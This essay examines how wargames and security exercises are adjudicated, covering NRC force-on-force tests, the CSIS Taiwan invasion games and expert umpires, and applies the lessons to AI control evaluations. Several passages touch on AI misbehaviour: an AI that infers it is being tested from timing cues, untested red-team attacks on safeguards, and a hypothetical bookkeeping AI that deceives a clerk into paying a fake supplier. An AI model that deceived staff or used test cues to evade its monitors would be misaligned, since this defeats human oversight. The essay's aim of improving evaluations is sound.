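The plan will have to deal with conflicts of interest. The NRC staff listed three safeguards against them: an independent attacking force, standard laser equipment from the NRC, and scenarios that the NRC writes with little input from the plant. The staff added that none of the three applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. The commissioners told the staff to look for unintended consequences of moving away from the NRC's lasers and attackers, so the commissioners seem to expect that at least two of the safeguards will be dropped.

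Lyman calls the industry's request to replace NRC-run exercises with observation "legally dubious". By law, the Commission "shall conduct" security evaluations at least every three years, including force-on-force exercises, and must mitigate conflicts of interest. The NRC's lawyers had no objection to the staff's paper, but that paper did not propose to end NRC-run exercises. A court may have to decide whether watching a plant test itself counts as conducting an evaluation.

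The commissioners also approved a change in how the NRC describes results. The staff had proposed to drop the words "effective" and "ineffective", which they blamed for a "win or lose" mindset and for disputes over scenarios. They had also proposed to stop treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself. The proposal has some merit, because a plant that faces a penalty for losing has good reason to dispute every detail of the scenario, and it may learn more if it can fail without one.

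But the NRC could have removed the penalty and still counted the failures. The staff wrote that without formal outcomes, the annual report to Congress will need a new format. The record of results, which shows eight failures in eight years, will presumably end. The commissioners told the staff to act promptly if they see "significant declines or adverse trends" in plants' performance, but trends in the exercises will be hard to spot if nobody records who won.

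NRC chair Ho Nieh defended the agency's approach to security in E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*. He said nuclear plants are among the country's best-protected industrial facilities and probably not the most attractive targets. He may be right, but much of the public evidence that the guards can stop an attack comes from the exercises that the NRC is about to stop running.

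### Attacks outside the definition

A fixed definition of the attacker makes it easier to compare plants. If one passes and another fails, both faced an adversary within the same limits, so the difference is more likely to lie in the defences. Plant owners also know how much they have to do. A requirement to stop any attack would be impossible to meet, and every failure would start an argument about whether the attackers had been too strong.

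The exercises are still only partly comparable, because inspectors tailor each scenario to the plant and use only part of the definition. The planned scoring method would make this a rule by capping the number of attacker abilities in any one scenario. The industry is writing the method, and NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a closed discussion of it with NEI in April. The NRC staff argue that the cap will keep scenarios challenging but reasonable, and that concentrating on the most probable abilities will make them more realistic. But a plant could then pass every exercise and still lose to an attacker who used everything the definition allows. GAO criticised the exercises of the 1990s for much the same omission.

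The staff are also dropping exercises for some tactics that the definition covers, because they are too hard to simulate fairly. Their example is "unattended openings", narrow pathways that cross a security boundary, which inspectors will assess by other means. Industry representatives say that such tactics have taken a lot of effort to stage and led to indeterminate results. These are good reasons to distrust an exercise that includes the tactics, but they don't make a terrorist less likely to use them. A group testing AI control could easily make the same choice by removing the attacks on which its scorers keep disagreeing. It should then list those attacks as untested, because leaving them out can only make the defence look better.

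The definition of harm can also become narrower. Lyman describes a proposed NRC rule under which a deliberate meltdown as severe as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 would not count as sabotage, because the expected radiation doses to the public would be within acceptable limits. If the exercises adopted that standard, an attack that now counts as a win for the attackers could count as a loss.

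The best-known gap is attack from the air. The planners of the September 2001 attacks considered a nuclear plant near New York but rejected it, partly because they wrongly believed that its airspace was protected. The NRC later strengthened its requirements for defending against ground attacks but, according to Lyman, never required plants to defend against jets or drones.

Leaving airliners out of the exercises is defensible. Guards with rifles can't stop a jet, so a mock attack would reveal little about the guards. Engineers can instead study what a crash would do to a reactor and strengthen the design. But the law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC has decided to end its requirement for such aircraft impact assessments, subject to conditions. Leaving out drones is harder to defend, because attackers on the ground could bring them, and an exercise could at least test whether the guards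 notice them.

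## Repeated rule-based games of a war over Taiwan

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, wrote one set of rules for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, played the war 24 times, and changed selected assumptions between games. The nuclear inspectors, by contrast, write a new scenario for every plant they test. The CSIS work is probably the strongest case for rigid adjudication, because the researchers published much of what a reader needs to argue with them.

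In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) asked whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would succeed, which assumptions most affected the result, and how heavy the losses would be. They wanted rules to decide each fight, with as little personal judgement as possible. The players included retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials, according to Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*.

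### Half a week in one turn

Each turn covered three and a half days. Ships, submarines and squadrons of aircraft moved on a map of the Western Pacific divided into hexagons about 600 kilometres across. Ground troops fought on a separate map of Taiwan with much smaller hexagons.

Each turn covered half a week and began with missiles launched from land, mostly Chinese ones aimed at ships and air bases. Players gave each squadron and task force an order for the whole turn, such as patrolling over Taiwan or attacking a port. The staff then resolved the fights in a set sequence. Otherwise, a warship at 30 knots could have crossed the whole map in one turn before anyone reacted.

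China could carry a limited tonnage across the strait each turn. New battalions and supplies for those already ashore both counted against this limit, which fell as American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles sank the landing ships. China therefore had to capture a working port or airfield before it ran out of ships.

The long turns partly solved the old problem of slow adjudication. The designers wanted each game to fit in a day, and most games covered about three weeks of war. But players could not change their orders during a turn in response to events. A staff member sat with each team and turned its intentions into game moves, so the players, like Reisswitz's, did not have to master the rules.

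### Where the tables came from

The designers used two methods to write the rules. One takes a rate from a past operation. For example, they assumed that Chinese troops would unload as efficiently as American troops did at Normandy and Okinawa. The other starts with the chance that a weapon hits its target and calculates the result of a battle from there. The second method suits new weapons better, but it can be too optimistic when it relies on peacetime tests. The US Air Force expected the AIM-9J air-to-air missile to hit 92% of the time, but it hit 13% of the time in Vietnam.

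The table for supersonic anti-ship missiles combines the two methods:

1. About 15% of the missiles fail at launch or malfunction, a figure from the 1991 Gulf War.
2. The defenders fire two interceptors at each missile. Each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3², or 91%.
3. Jamming and close-range defences stop 70% of the missiles that get through.
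4. A further 10% miss because their guidance fails.
5. Each side also has a 5% chance of a catastrophic mistake, such as a crew that reacts too late.

The staff then rolled a 20-sided die for each salvo of 25 missiles.

| Roll | 1–6 | 7–13 | 14–17 | 18–19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on the task force | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | All ships destroyed |

In the designers' example, Chinese bombers fire four salvoes at three American warships. The rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, which give one hit, none, two hits and none. The staff assign the three hits at random. Each ship takes one, and all three are out of action. The roll of 20 allows for the rare disaster, which the Newport rules left out.

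Readers can check this table against the figures behind it, which they couldn't do if an umpire simply announced three hits. Multiplying the chances in the first four steps (0.85 × 0.09 × 0.3 × 0.9) gives about 2% of missiles hitting, or half a hit per salvo. Rolls of 1 to 19 on the table average 1.1 hits, about twice as many, even without counting the disaster on a 20. The explanation printed with the table doesn't seem to account for the difference. The designers thought the 70% figure for interceptors was optimistic, so the harsher table may be more realistic.

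Two games with rigid rules can still produce very different results. In *Assassin's Mace*, a game that American war colleges use for teaching, an American F-35 fighter and a Chinese J-20 each have a 50% chance of destroying the other when they attack. Cancian and colleagues rejected this rule because air forces have usually lost fewer than 1% of their aircraft per flight, and only about 2% in the Battle of Britain.

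### Changing one assumption, or several

The designers gave every uncertain assumption a most likely value, which they called the base case. In the base case, for instance, the United States joins the war at once and Japan lets American aircraft use bases on its territory. The designers also chose a plausible alternative, called an excursion, for many of the assumptions. In one excursion Japan stays neutral, and in another the United States waits two weeks before fighting.

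Ideally, designers change one assumption and keep everything else the same, so that any change in the result comes from that assumption or from chance, including the choices of different players. But the project had identified 25 variables, which allow 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) combinations even with only two values each. Changing each variable once and playing three games of each version would still have taken 75 games, on top of the base games.

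The team mostly changed several assumptions together. According to the appendix, three games used the base case throughout. Four changed only the base-case assumption that the JASSM-ER, an American cruise missile designed for targets on land, can hit ships. In those four games, it could not. Most of the other 17 games changed at least three assumptions.

| Scenario | Result | Average US aircraft lost | Average US ships lost | Average Chinese ships lost |
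|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Two Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China | 270 | 17 | 138 |
| Pessimistic | Three Chinese defeats, the rest stalemates | 484 | 14 | 113 |
| Optimistic | Quick Chinese defeat | 200 | 8 | 129 |
| Taiwan alone (one game) | Chinese victory after ten weeks | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| "Ragnarok" (one game) | Chinese victory | Only those on Guam or carriers | 62 | Two-thirds of the landing fleet |

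"Pessimistic" here means worse for Taiwan. China had still not won a clear victory against American intervention, so the designers created the Ragnarok scenario to find out what that would take. In this scenario, Japan stayed neutral and American bombers took no part in the fighting.

In two of the three base games, the Chinese troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third, they captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept it closed. The United States lost two aircraft carriers in each of the three games.

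Dice decided the fights, but the staff had to use judgement to score the games. Most games stopped after about three weeks of war, and the staff placed the result on a scale from Chinese victory to Chinese defeat. They classed three of the pessimistic games as stalemates leaning towards China, and some might have ended in a Chinese victory if play had continued.

### Which assumptions mattered

The designers rated two assumptions as decisive: whether the United States fought at all, and whether it could use its bases in Japan. They also found large effects from a two-week delay in American combat, a slow Taiwanese response, and a JASSM-ER missile that could not hit ships. Weakening ships' missile defences on both sides helped Taiwan, because China had far more ships within range of enemy missiles.

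Some assumptions that military experts argue about hardly mattered. Giving the United States better pilots and stealth fighters made little difference, because about 90% of the aircraft that it and its allies lost were destroyed on the ground.

The games isolated the effects of individual assumptions less well than the ratings suggest. The appendix lists Japanese neutrality in only one game, Ragnarok, where the American bombers were missing too, and Cancian and colleagues acknowledge that the bombers might have changed the result. The designers inferred the importance of the Japanese bases from how the war unfolded and did not measure it by changing that assumption alone. Their inference is plausible, since fighters based on Guam would have had to fly much farther.

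They could explain the JASSM-ER's importance in the same way. The United States had only about 450 long-range missiles built to attack ships, and in the base games it fired all of them within a week. It had about 3,650 JASSM-ERs, so letting these attack ships, even badly, gave it many more shots at the landing fleet.

### What a single game would have missed

In one game, the Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. If CSIS had played only this game, its researchers might have concluded that an invasion was hopeless. Other players chose better plans, and this result turned out to be an outlier. Repeating the game under the same rules let the researchers tell whether a loss came from the player's plan or from China's position.

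Published assumptions also let critics say exactly where they disagree. Someone who doubts that the JASSM-ER can hit a moving ship can skip the base games and look at the ones where it can't. Someone who thinks Taiwan would surrender can reject the whole set, because every game assumes that Taiwan fights. Critics of an umpired game can more easily end up arguing about the umpire.

*Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* (The China Project, 2023) pointed out that most military wargames are classified, which makes them harder to dispute. American officials have said that the Pentagon's own games against China go badly. Cancian and colleagues suggest several reasons why those results differ from theirs, including deliberately harsh scenarios, games that cover only the first few days, and umpires who rule from personal opinion. Outsiders can't tell which reasons are right, because they don't know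 the assumptions behind the Pentagon's games.

CSIS's openness has limits too. The researchers kept some models private until a security review, because one researcher holds a clearance. The appendix lists the assumptions behind each game but not who won, so readers can't redo the comparisons. The game counts are also inconsistent, with 18 pessimistic games and one optimistic game in the appendix but 19 and two in the results chapter, which would bring the total to 26.

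The rules also changed a little. According to the summary, the same rules applied in every game, but the methods chapter describes how the team adjusted them as players pointed out mistakes. For example, some players with experience in the Pacific explained that the US Navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, so the designers added them. This made later games more realistic but slightly less comparable with earlier ones. A dated list of the changes would have let readers judge how much they mattered.

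### Plans that the rules did not cover

Players surprised the designers, who welcomed it. Designers who play their own game many times tend to settle on a few favourite strategies, and outsiders bring new ones. Most of the new ideas failed, but some worked well enough that the team did more research and designed new scenarios to test them. The question of whether the JASSM-ER could hit ships also became a priority only after several games had shown how much depended on it.

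The existing rules still covered many surprises. In three games China first seized Penghu, a group of islands off Taiwan's west coast, as a base for the main landing. It won the islands but lost too many landing ships to go further. In another game the American side tried to fly an army brigade into Taiwan and lost two of its three battalions in the air. The tables covered islands, ships and transport aircraft, so nobody had to invent a ruling.

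When a plausible move fell outside the rules, the umpires of the CSIS games used their own judgement, so in those cases the games were semi-rigid, much like Reisswitz's. The list of games does not show how often this happened or which results it affected.

The designers excluded other ideas altogether. Players "often had imaginative initiatives" for cyberattacks, special forces and new weapons, but the game allowed only capabilities that a country had demonstrated or had concrete plans to field. A cyberattack could cut power to some Chinese ports and reduce China's sea transport by 20% for one turn, but it could not shut down the country's electricity. Some players suggested that China might mine American ports, but the designers doubted that it could do so unnoticed.

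This limit on moves prevents players from winning with imaginary weapons, which is sensible for a war only a few years away. A similar limit would be riskier in a control evaluation, because new models appear every few months. If the red team could use only attacks that some AI has already carried out, evaluators would learn little about a more capable model.

Other omissions came from the scenario. China had already decided to invade, the players could not use nuclear weapons, and the staff had worked out China's opening bombardment of Taiwan in advance. China also could not choose a long bombardment or a blockade instead of invading, though the designers thought either might appeal to a cautious government.

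CSIS later built a separate set of games for the blockade, and its *Lights Out?* (2025) describes 26 of them. The designers combined different assumptions over 20 weeks of game time, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). The Chinese side's actions ranged from coast guard inspections of merchant ships to missile strikes on American and Japanese bases. Other variables included whether Japan fought and whether Taiwan had extra cargo ships. The designers called some combinations "uninteresting" because one side was so much stronger that the result was not in doubt.

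CSIS concluded that a blockade could cause Taiwan serious hardship, especially by cutting its energy supply, but would also be risky and potentially damaging for China, because it could grow into a large war. CSIS could not have learned this from its earlier invasion games, however often it repeated them. An expert umpire could have let the player for China try a blockade during one of those games, but the rulings would have had much less evidence behind them.

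### Are 24 games enough?

Twenty-four games, most of them with different assumptions, are weak statistical evidence. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) make a more general criticism. They are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government research centre, and they use "analytic" for wargames that work like scientific experiments. Most of the self-described analytic games they had reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, allow for errors and biases, or include enough control games. Players also differ in background and mood, and they tend to act more readily in a game than in reality. League and Dawson do not single out CSIS, but much of their criticism applies to its games.

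In the clearest comparison in the CSIS project, China suffered a decisive defeat in two of three base games, where the JASSM-ER could hit ships, and in one of three games where it could not. (The appendix lists four games with only this change, but the results chapter covers three.) If the missile made no difference and the three defeats fell at random among the six games, the base games would still have had at least two of them half the time.

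The losses are just as hard to interpret. The United States lost 168 aircraft in one base game and 372 in another. That difference of 204, under identical assumptions, is almost as large as the difference of 214 between the average losses in the base and pessimistic games. In the pessimistic games, American losses ranged from 90 aircraft to 774, and the designers attribute most of that variation to strategy. Some teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan, where Chinese missiles destroyed them on the ground.

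Cancian and colleagues had already conceded most of this in 2023. They write that their numbers are not statistically significant projections, and that when an assumption changes between games and the result differs, this does not prove that the assumption caused the difference. In their example, one team fires its missiles quickly and another saves them, and the two games also differ in the quality of Taiwan's army. It would be wrong to conclude that the army's quality affects how fast the other side fires its missiles. They use the games to form judgements about how the war would work, and argue that many games are a better basis for this than one.

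The reply is fair, but it defends some of their findings better than others. Whoever was playing, Chinese troops always got ashore, and the United States could never move significant forces onto the island. None of the 18 pessimistic games ended in a clear Chinese victory. In 18 repeats of a single scenario, that result would put the chance of such a victory below about 15%, with 95% confidence. These games differed from one another and many stopped early, but most of the changes favoured China, so the record is still decent evidence about the game. The evidence for the exact ranking of the assumptions is much weaker.

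Consistency between games can also come from the rules. The designers warn against confusing what they learned from play with what they had put into the models. Their figure of 90% of aircraft lost on the ground depends partly on how many parked aircraft the rules let a missile destroy. Yet they use it to argue that the Air Force should buy more and cheaper fighters. If the rule is wrong, more games would repeat the mistake, as the Newport games did with the Japanese torpedo.

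League and Dawson want to use AI players to run more games, since software can play hundreds in hours. In their small first attempt, two AI-run countries with nuclear weapons avoided war over a disputed border, and did so again after the researchers gave one of them extra tactical weapons. When the researchers instead told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. This suggests that the goal mattered more than the weapons, but League and Dawson say they can't tell from only a few games of each version.

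They also warn that running one AI model a thousand times measures that model's habits very precisely without correcting them. Control evaluations can have the same weakness. A developer may learn almost exactly how often one red-team model beats the safeguards without knowing how a model with different habits would attack.

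## Expert umpires in present-day professional wargames

The CSIS umpires used their own judgement only when a player did something the rules did not cover. In many professional wargames, though, experts decide most of the outcomes because nobody has the data to write a rule. Mouat's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of slides from the British Defence Academy, lists politics, morale, influence and cyber operations as "unmeasurable".

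### Matters without tables

Some of these subjects have little or no history. Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College, puts the number of information campaigns waged during a regional nuclear war at zero or close to it. Other subjects have a history, but nobody can turn it into odds. At the college's 2022 forum on adjudication, Craig Koerner, who directs one of its gaming groups, gave the example of a headquarters so overloaded that it misses a vulnerable unit slipping past, which he had no idea how to model.

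Deterrence is even harder to judge, because the umpires have to decide whether a threat changed the other side's mind. In their record of the event, Burns and colleagues report that players misread or miss signals that the senders thought were obvious. After each move, umpires can at least use a form to ask both sides what they meant and what they understood.

Staff can sometimes turn a judgement into a rule. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory invented a "Q-score" to help it rule on deception in one of its games. The score measured how well Red had worked out what it was looking at. Red also had to describe what it was attacking and where it was aiming, and the staff assessed each target separately. This probably made the rulings more consistent, but someone still had to decide how much a given score should count.

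Experts have gaps in their knowledge too. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the Naval War College, doubted that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea, since today's officers have practised their profession in peacetime. Often the only argument for using expert umpires is that nobody has a better method.

### Models and experts at the 2022 forum

The speakers described games at almost every point between a computer model and a room full of specialists.

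| Game | Run by | Who or what decides outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| BrainSTORM | Group W | A computer simulation of a whole campaign |
| Halsey Alfa | Naval War College | Staff using tables, in the semi-rigid style |
| Operational Wargaming System | Army Futures Command | A rule book, with advice from experts |
| 360 games | Navy Warfare Development Command | Experts, sometimes with computer models |
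| Global 14B | Naval War College | Experts |
| Debate-style games | CNA | Experts who argue until they settle on a plausible result |

The models made it possible to run games quickly and many times. BrainSTORM could simulate 30 days of ground combat in seconds, with up to ten brigades on each side, and its developers used it for a tournament of 30 games. In Halsey Alfa, students play two or three scenarios repeatedly, and every team can see the spreadsheets that determine its losses. Koerner said that after enough games certain patterns recur, including many ways to get killed quickly.

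Expert umpires have to work fast in a large game. Global 14B's players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, which the umpires condensed into 214 pieces of feedback. In a typical five-day game with two moves a day, umpires have about two hours per move, and sorting the orders can take a third of that. If Global 14B followed that timetable, its umpires had 80 minutes left for 683 orders, or one every seven seconds. Twenty umpires working in parallel would have had a little over two minutes per order.

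The 360 games avoid the rush by running over email. The players have two weeks to plan a move, and the umpires have two weeks to rule on it. A lead adjudicator then reviews the decisions so that the staff can tell players which assumptions and documents a result is based on. Because each move takes so long, a game usually lasts only two to four moves.

None of the speakers reported a trial in which different adjudicators ruled on the same moves. They described what had worked for them, often over many years. The Naval Postgraduate School, for example, had run 92 games since 2009, and CNA ran ten to twenty a year. Even with that much experience, umpires rarely find out whether their rulings about an imaginary war were right.

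### The umpire as the strongest player

People usually think of umpires as neutral. Downes-Martin, in *Adjudication* (2013), an article for the Naval War College's journal, argues that in games about unfamiliar problems they are players, and the dominant ones. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. In familiar kinds of combat, physics and past statistics show what could happen, and dice pick one of the possibilities.
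2. In an unfamiliar war, the umpires decide what could happen, which of the possibilities did happen, and what each side learns about it.
3. They often pick the outcome that will lead players to the questions the sponsor cares about, so they also have to forecast what the players will do next.
4. They know no more about such a war than the players do.
5. They are therefore making up the rules as they go along, from a position of ignorance, and the players can only respond to what they are told.

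Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, studied the records of Cold War games played by senior American officials. The officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the control group asked them outright whether they would. In one of the few exceptions, the team playing the Soviet Union had drafted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, and the strike went ahead without the team giving the order. Someone at the forum said that the control group should have asked first, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. The players said that they could not think of anything else to do and might have chosen differently with more time. If a researcher counts this game as a decision to use nuclear weapons, the umpires may have made that decision.

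A possible reply to the fourth step is that umpires can bring in better advisers. Downes-Martin asks why those advisers aren't playing instead. Robert Rubel, a colleague at the college, suggested that a game may need specialists in a subject such as logistics to be realistic, even though the game isn't about that subject and the players have no time for it. Downes-Martin accepts this but warns that the side issue can then take over the game, because the specialists sit with the umpires, who are its most powerful players.

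He also cites psychological research on overconfidence. In one set of experiments, the least competent quarter of people rated themselves in the second-highest quarter. Other studies found that experienced people overestimate their control over events that involve chance. These studies measured people in general, and he offers no measurements of wargame umpires.

Downes-Martin proposes that analysts study the control group in the same way they study the players. Every team, including the control group, would write down what it thinks the other teams are trying to achieve and what it thinks they believe about it. With each decision, it would also record the effect it wants, the message it means to send and the risks it sees. Analysts would then compare the message sent with the message received.

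In a control exercise, for example, an umpire might imagine that an employee is on holiday and rule that she doesn't answer Red's email. Red may conclude that she has reported it, and stop writing to employees. Without the umpire's note, an analyst could decide that Red thought deceiving staff was unlikely to work.

The proposal has been tested less than the argument might suggest. Downes-Martin's example is a 2009 game on nuclear deterrence, whose analysis compared the messages that the player teams sent and received. The analysis did not cover the umpires, though he thinks it easily could have. His own evidence also gives reason to doubt his questionnaire, because he cites research showing that people often give wrong explanations for their decisions while feeling sure of them. In the 2011 conference version of the argument, he noted that people's statements about their beliefs are unreliable.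 Comparing messages seems more useful than asking direct questions, since it can reveal a misunderstanding that neither side knew about.

### Rule writers have some of the same power

Downes-Martin's argument is about free adjudication of unfamiliar problems, and he treats the rules of ordinary combat as known. But the college at Newport cut the value of one dive-bombing attack in its tables to a twelfth in two years, which suggests that those rules were less well known than he assumes. The people who wrote the tables were also deciding how the world works, but they did it before the game rather than during it.

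Rubel describes a more recent case in an essay that CNA published. The Naval War College was using a RAND computer simulation to rule on moves in a large student game, and the air commanders on the Blue side kept complaining about the results. After a long search, the staff found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. A programmer had written that part before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use, and no later update had changed it. If the right figure was 75%, Blue had to fly three times as many night missions as it should have for the same effect. Rubel worried about what decisions people had based on the program in those years.

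Downes-Martin attributes three powers to umpires: deciding what could happen, what did happen, and what each side learns. In a rigid game, the rule writer holds the first power. Dice or a formula determine what did happen, so nobody can pick the result that suits the sponsor. But the control group still decides what each side learns, as Reisswitz's umpire did when he delayed a dispatch. The argument therefore counts fully against free adjudication and largely against rigid adjudication.

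A written rule is easier to check than an umpire's opinion, but that only helps if someone checks it. In Rubel's case, nobody did until players got angry. If an umpire had made the same mistake, the air commanders could have told him about night-vision goggles, and he could have changed his mind that afternoon.

Players can also exploit a program in ways an umpire would notice. CNA mentions a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computer training game, with his ships' radars switched off. When the program changed from two-minute turns to 30-second turns, he knew missiles were coming, so he turned the radars on and fired. An AI might pick up a similar clue from the timing of a test.

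Designers could extend Downes-Martin's proposal to cover this by recording, for every important number in the rules, who wrote it, when, on what evidence, and whether the writer had a stake in the result. In a control evaluation, the record should include whoever writes the scoring rubric.

### Disagreement, rank and hand waves

Pellegrino calls the most common quarrel in expert-run games "SME-on-SME violence" (an SME is a subject-matter expert). Players know only their own part of the battle, and when a ruling goes against their expectations, they decide the umpires are incompetent. The umpires, who can see everything, think the same of the players. Both may be right about what they have seen, because officers' careers can differ widely. Some players then stop taking the game seriously, which spoils the later moves as well as the disputed one.

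Umpires also disagree with each other. Jeff Appleget, who teaches wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School, warned that a panel of experts can wreck a game's timetable if it can't reach a conclusion quickly. He recommends testing the panel in a rehearsal, just as designers test the rules.

A panel may avoid disagreement by deferring to one person. Mouat's list of adjudication methods includes "Senior Officer Present", alongside voting and results tables. Appleget said that when a group has to reach consensus, the game needs a strong facilitator to stop the loudest voice from dominating. Downes-Martin argues in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* that a game's director has to manage its powerful stakeholders from the design through to the final report.

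His example of deference is the Midway rehearsal. He writes that the Japanese leaders were too senior for anyone to challenge their belief that American carriers would not appear on their flank. People may well have kept quiet because of rank, but in Fuchida and Okumiya's account Ugaki, who presided, took the danger of a flank attack more seriously than the carrier staff did.

The third failure is the "hand wave", in which an umpire allows something without working out whether it is possible. Rubel's example is a brigade of marines that joins up with its heavy equipment at sea, which nobody had shown to be feasible. He thinks a hand wave can be justified in a game about future forces, as long as someone keeps track of the assumption. Otherwise a senior reader of the final report cannot tell that the result depends on it.

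Unexplained rulings mislead the players too. An umpire may tell Blue that it has lost a given percentage of its force without saying why, and he may not know exactly why himself. Blue then plans its next move around a guess. Rubel points out that a real commander's ignorance has different causes, although umpires sometimes defend such rulings as the fog of war. He also describes games that skip ahead to stay on schedule, so the umpires have to invent all the decisions the players would have made in between. He says this rarely, if ever, appears in game reports.

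### Written reasons and rotation

Rubel's remedy is for umpires to keep a record of the major assumptions behind each ruling. In practice, an umpire could do this in five steps:

1. Write down the move as he understands it, and check with the player if it is unclear.
2. List the facts he is relying on, and separately the things he is assuming.
3. Write down the odds of success before deciding the result.
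4. Record the result and what each side will hear about it.
5. If he overrules a table or a model, keep its answer next to his own, with the reason.

The fifth step would have preserved Okumiya's nine hits at the Midway rehearsal. It also helps with trust. Yanoschik, who worked on army experiments at Fort Benning, warns that participants lose confidence in a simulation if the staff override it without procedures that everyone knows beforehand. Turnitsa describes a touch-screen design that could let referees accept, modify or ignore a computed result. Such software could automatically save both the computed result and the referee's decision.

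Nobody can write out five steps for each of 683 orders in 80 minutes, so umpires have to save written reasons for rulings that could change the outcome of the game. And if people often misidentify the causes of their own decisions, an umpire's note may leave out something that influenced the ruling, such as a dislike of the Red commander. The note still lets someone else check whether the stated assumptions are true and whether the ruling follows from them.

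Rotating umpires spreads any steady bias, which an umpire can't see in his own notes, evenly across the safeguards being tested. Suppose Anna rules for Red in 60% of doubtful cases and Ben in 40% of the same cases. If Anna umpires every test of one safeguard and Ben every test of another, the second will look better by up to 20 percentage points even if the two are equally good. If each umpires a random half of the tests of each safeguard, Red will win an average of 50% of doubtful cases against both.

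The evaluators should also have Anna and Ben rule separately on some of the same moves, or they will never learn that the two differ. Changing umpires mid-game is riskier, because the new umpire may contradict what the previous one told the players. Rotation also does not correct a bias that all the umpires share. The forum's speakers did not describe using rotation, so the case for it here rests on the arithmetic rather than experience in wargames.

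### A panel ruling, step by step

A panel can reduce the influence of any one umpire, but only if its members give their estimates before they hear each other's. In the invented firm, Red's bookkeeping AI is trying to steal money and tells a clerk that a new supplier needs payment today. The rules do not cover the clerk's response, so five panellists have to decide whether she pays at once or phones her manager.

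1. The control group gives all five the same half-page about the message, the clerk's workload and the firm's payment rules.
2. Without talking, each panellist picks a card showing the chance that she pays at once. The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1* (2017) is a set made for this kind of poll, with cards for 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100%. They pick 10, 30, 30, 50 and 90.
3. A member of staff writes down all five figures and takes the median, the middle one, which is 30%.
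4. The panellists with the highest and lowest figures explain them. The one who said 90% has noticed that the firm requires a phone call only for larger payments. The one who said 10% just thinks that clerks are careful.
5. All five vote again in secret, and pick 30, 50, 70, 70 and 90. The median is now 70%.
6. A program draws a number from 1 to 100, and the clerk pays if it is 70 or lower. It draws 44, so Red gets the money.
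7. The staff file both votes, the reasons and the draw.

The number has to be drawn after the final vote. At the first estimate of 30%, a draw of 44 would have meant that Red failed, so a panellist who had already seen the draw could have decided the result by changing a vote.

The median limits the effect of one extreme estimate. The mean of the first vote is 42%, which is higher than three of the five estimates. If the highest estimate had been 100% instead of 90%, the mean would have risen to 44% while the median stayed at 30%. But using the median also meant disregarding the only person who had read the payment rules properly. The second vote corrects this, but rank and eloquence can influence it, so the staff should keep the first vote as well. The jump from 30% to 70% also shows that the outcome depends on one detail of the scenario, which the designers should state more clearly.

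Evaluators can use the draw to continue the game and the 70% to calculate the score. Over many such rulings, this keeps the luck of individual draws out of the estimate.

Numbers convey probabilities better than words do. Mouat points out that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance. The Game Crafter's deck labels its 50% card "probable", which many people would read as more than 50%.

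Wargamers already use parts of this method. Appleget listed voting and mean probabilities among the ways to settle a matrix game, in which players argue about what their actions would achieve. In *Expressing Uncertainty*, a talk for wargamers, Jones, of the University of St Andrews, has the audience answer quiz questions alone and then in small groups. She then asks whether the groups followed the outlier or the dominant view. She also lists hierarchy among the things that can affect how a group plays.

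Her quiz, which she takes from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, also rewards people for reporting their confidence honestly. They rate their certainty from 5 to 10. At a rating of 7, a right answer earns 16 points and a wrong one loses 24, while at 10 a right answer earns 25 and a wrong one loses 75. Someone who is 70% sure can therefore expect 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 24 = 4 points with a rating of 7, but 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 75 = −5 points with a rating of 10.

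Most wargame rulings can't be scored this way, because nobody knows the right answer. But a control group could test its panellists on questions with known answers, such as how often staff at similar firms fell for a practice scam, and replace those who are badly overconfident. Jones says she has yet to see a game that records how uncertain its players are, so wargamers have little evidence on how well any of this would work for them. Panellists who all had the same training may also make the same mistakes, even if they vote in secret, and this applies to AI judges too.

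### Whether more detail makes a better game

All these remedies take time, and Jeremy Sepinsky, CNA's lead wargame designer, thinks designers can easily spend too much of it on rigour. He writes in *Is It a Wargame?* (2021) that some of the best-researched games he took part in had little lasting effect on their sponsors, while many of his quickly assembled games, with light adjudication, made sponsors think hard about their plans. As a warning, he cites The Campaign for North Africa, a board game so detailed that ten players reportedly need almost 1,500 hours to finish it.

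He wants games to be more rigorous, as long as this doesn't spoil the experience for the players. He says designers can build a game with verified combat tables if a sponsor needs one, but he objects to judging every game by the accuracy of its inputs.

At the forum he gave the further reason that people can't predict their own decisions, so even if the players are the officials who would be in charge, they may act differently in a real crisis. He concluded that this error is much larger than any error in the combat results. Downes-Martin and Sepinsky start from the same research, but Downes-Martin infers that umpires need closer study, while Sepinsky infers that a plausible story agreed by experts is accurate enough for most purposes.

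A hypothetical example shows when Sepinsky is right. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the players' behaviour makes a result uncertain by 20 points and the adjudication by 5, the total uncertainty is √(400 + 25), or 20.6 points. Perfect adjudication would reduce it only to 20, so a year of work on the tables would hardly be worthwhile.

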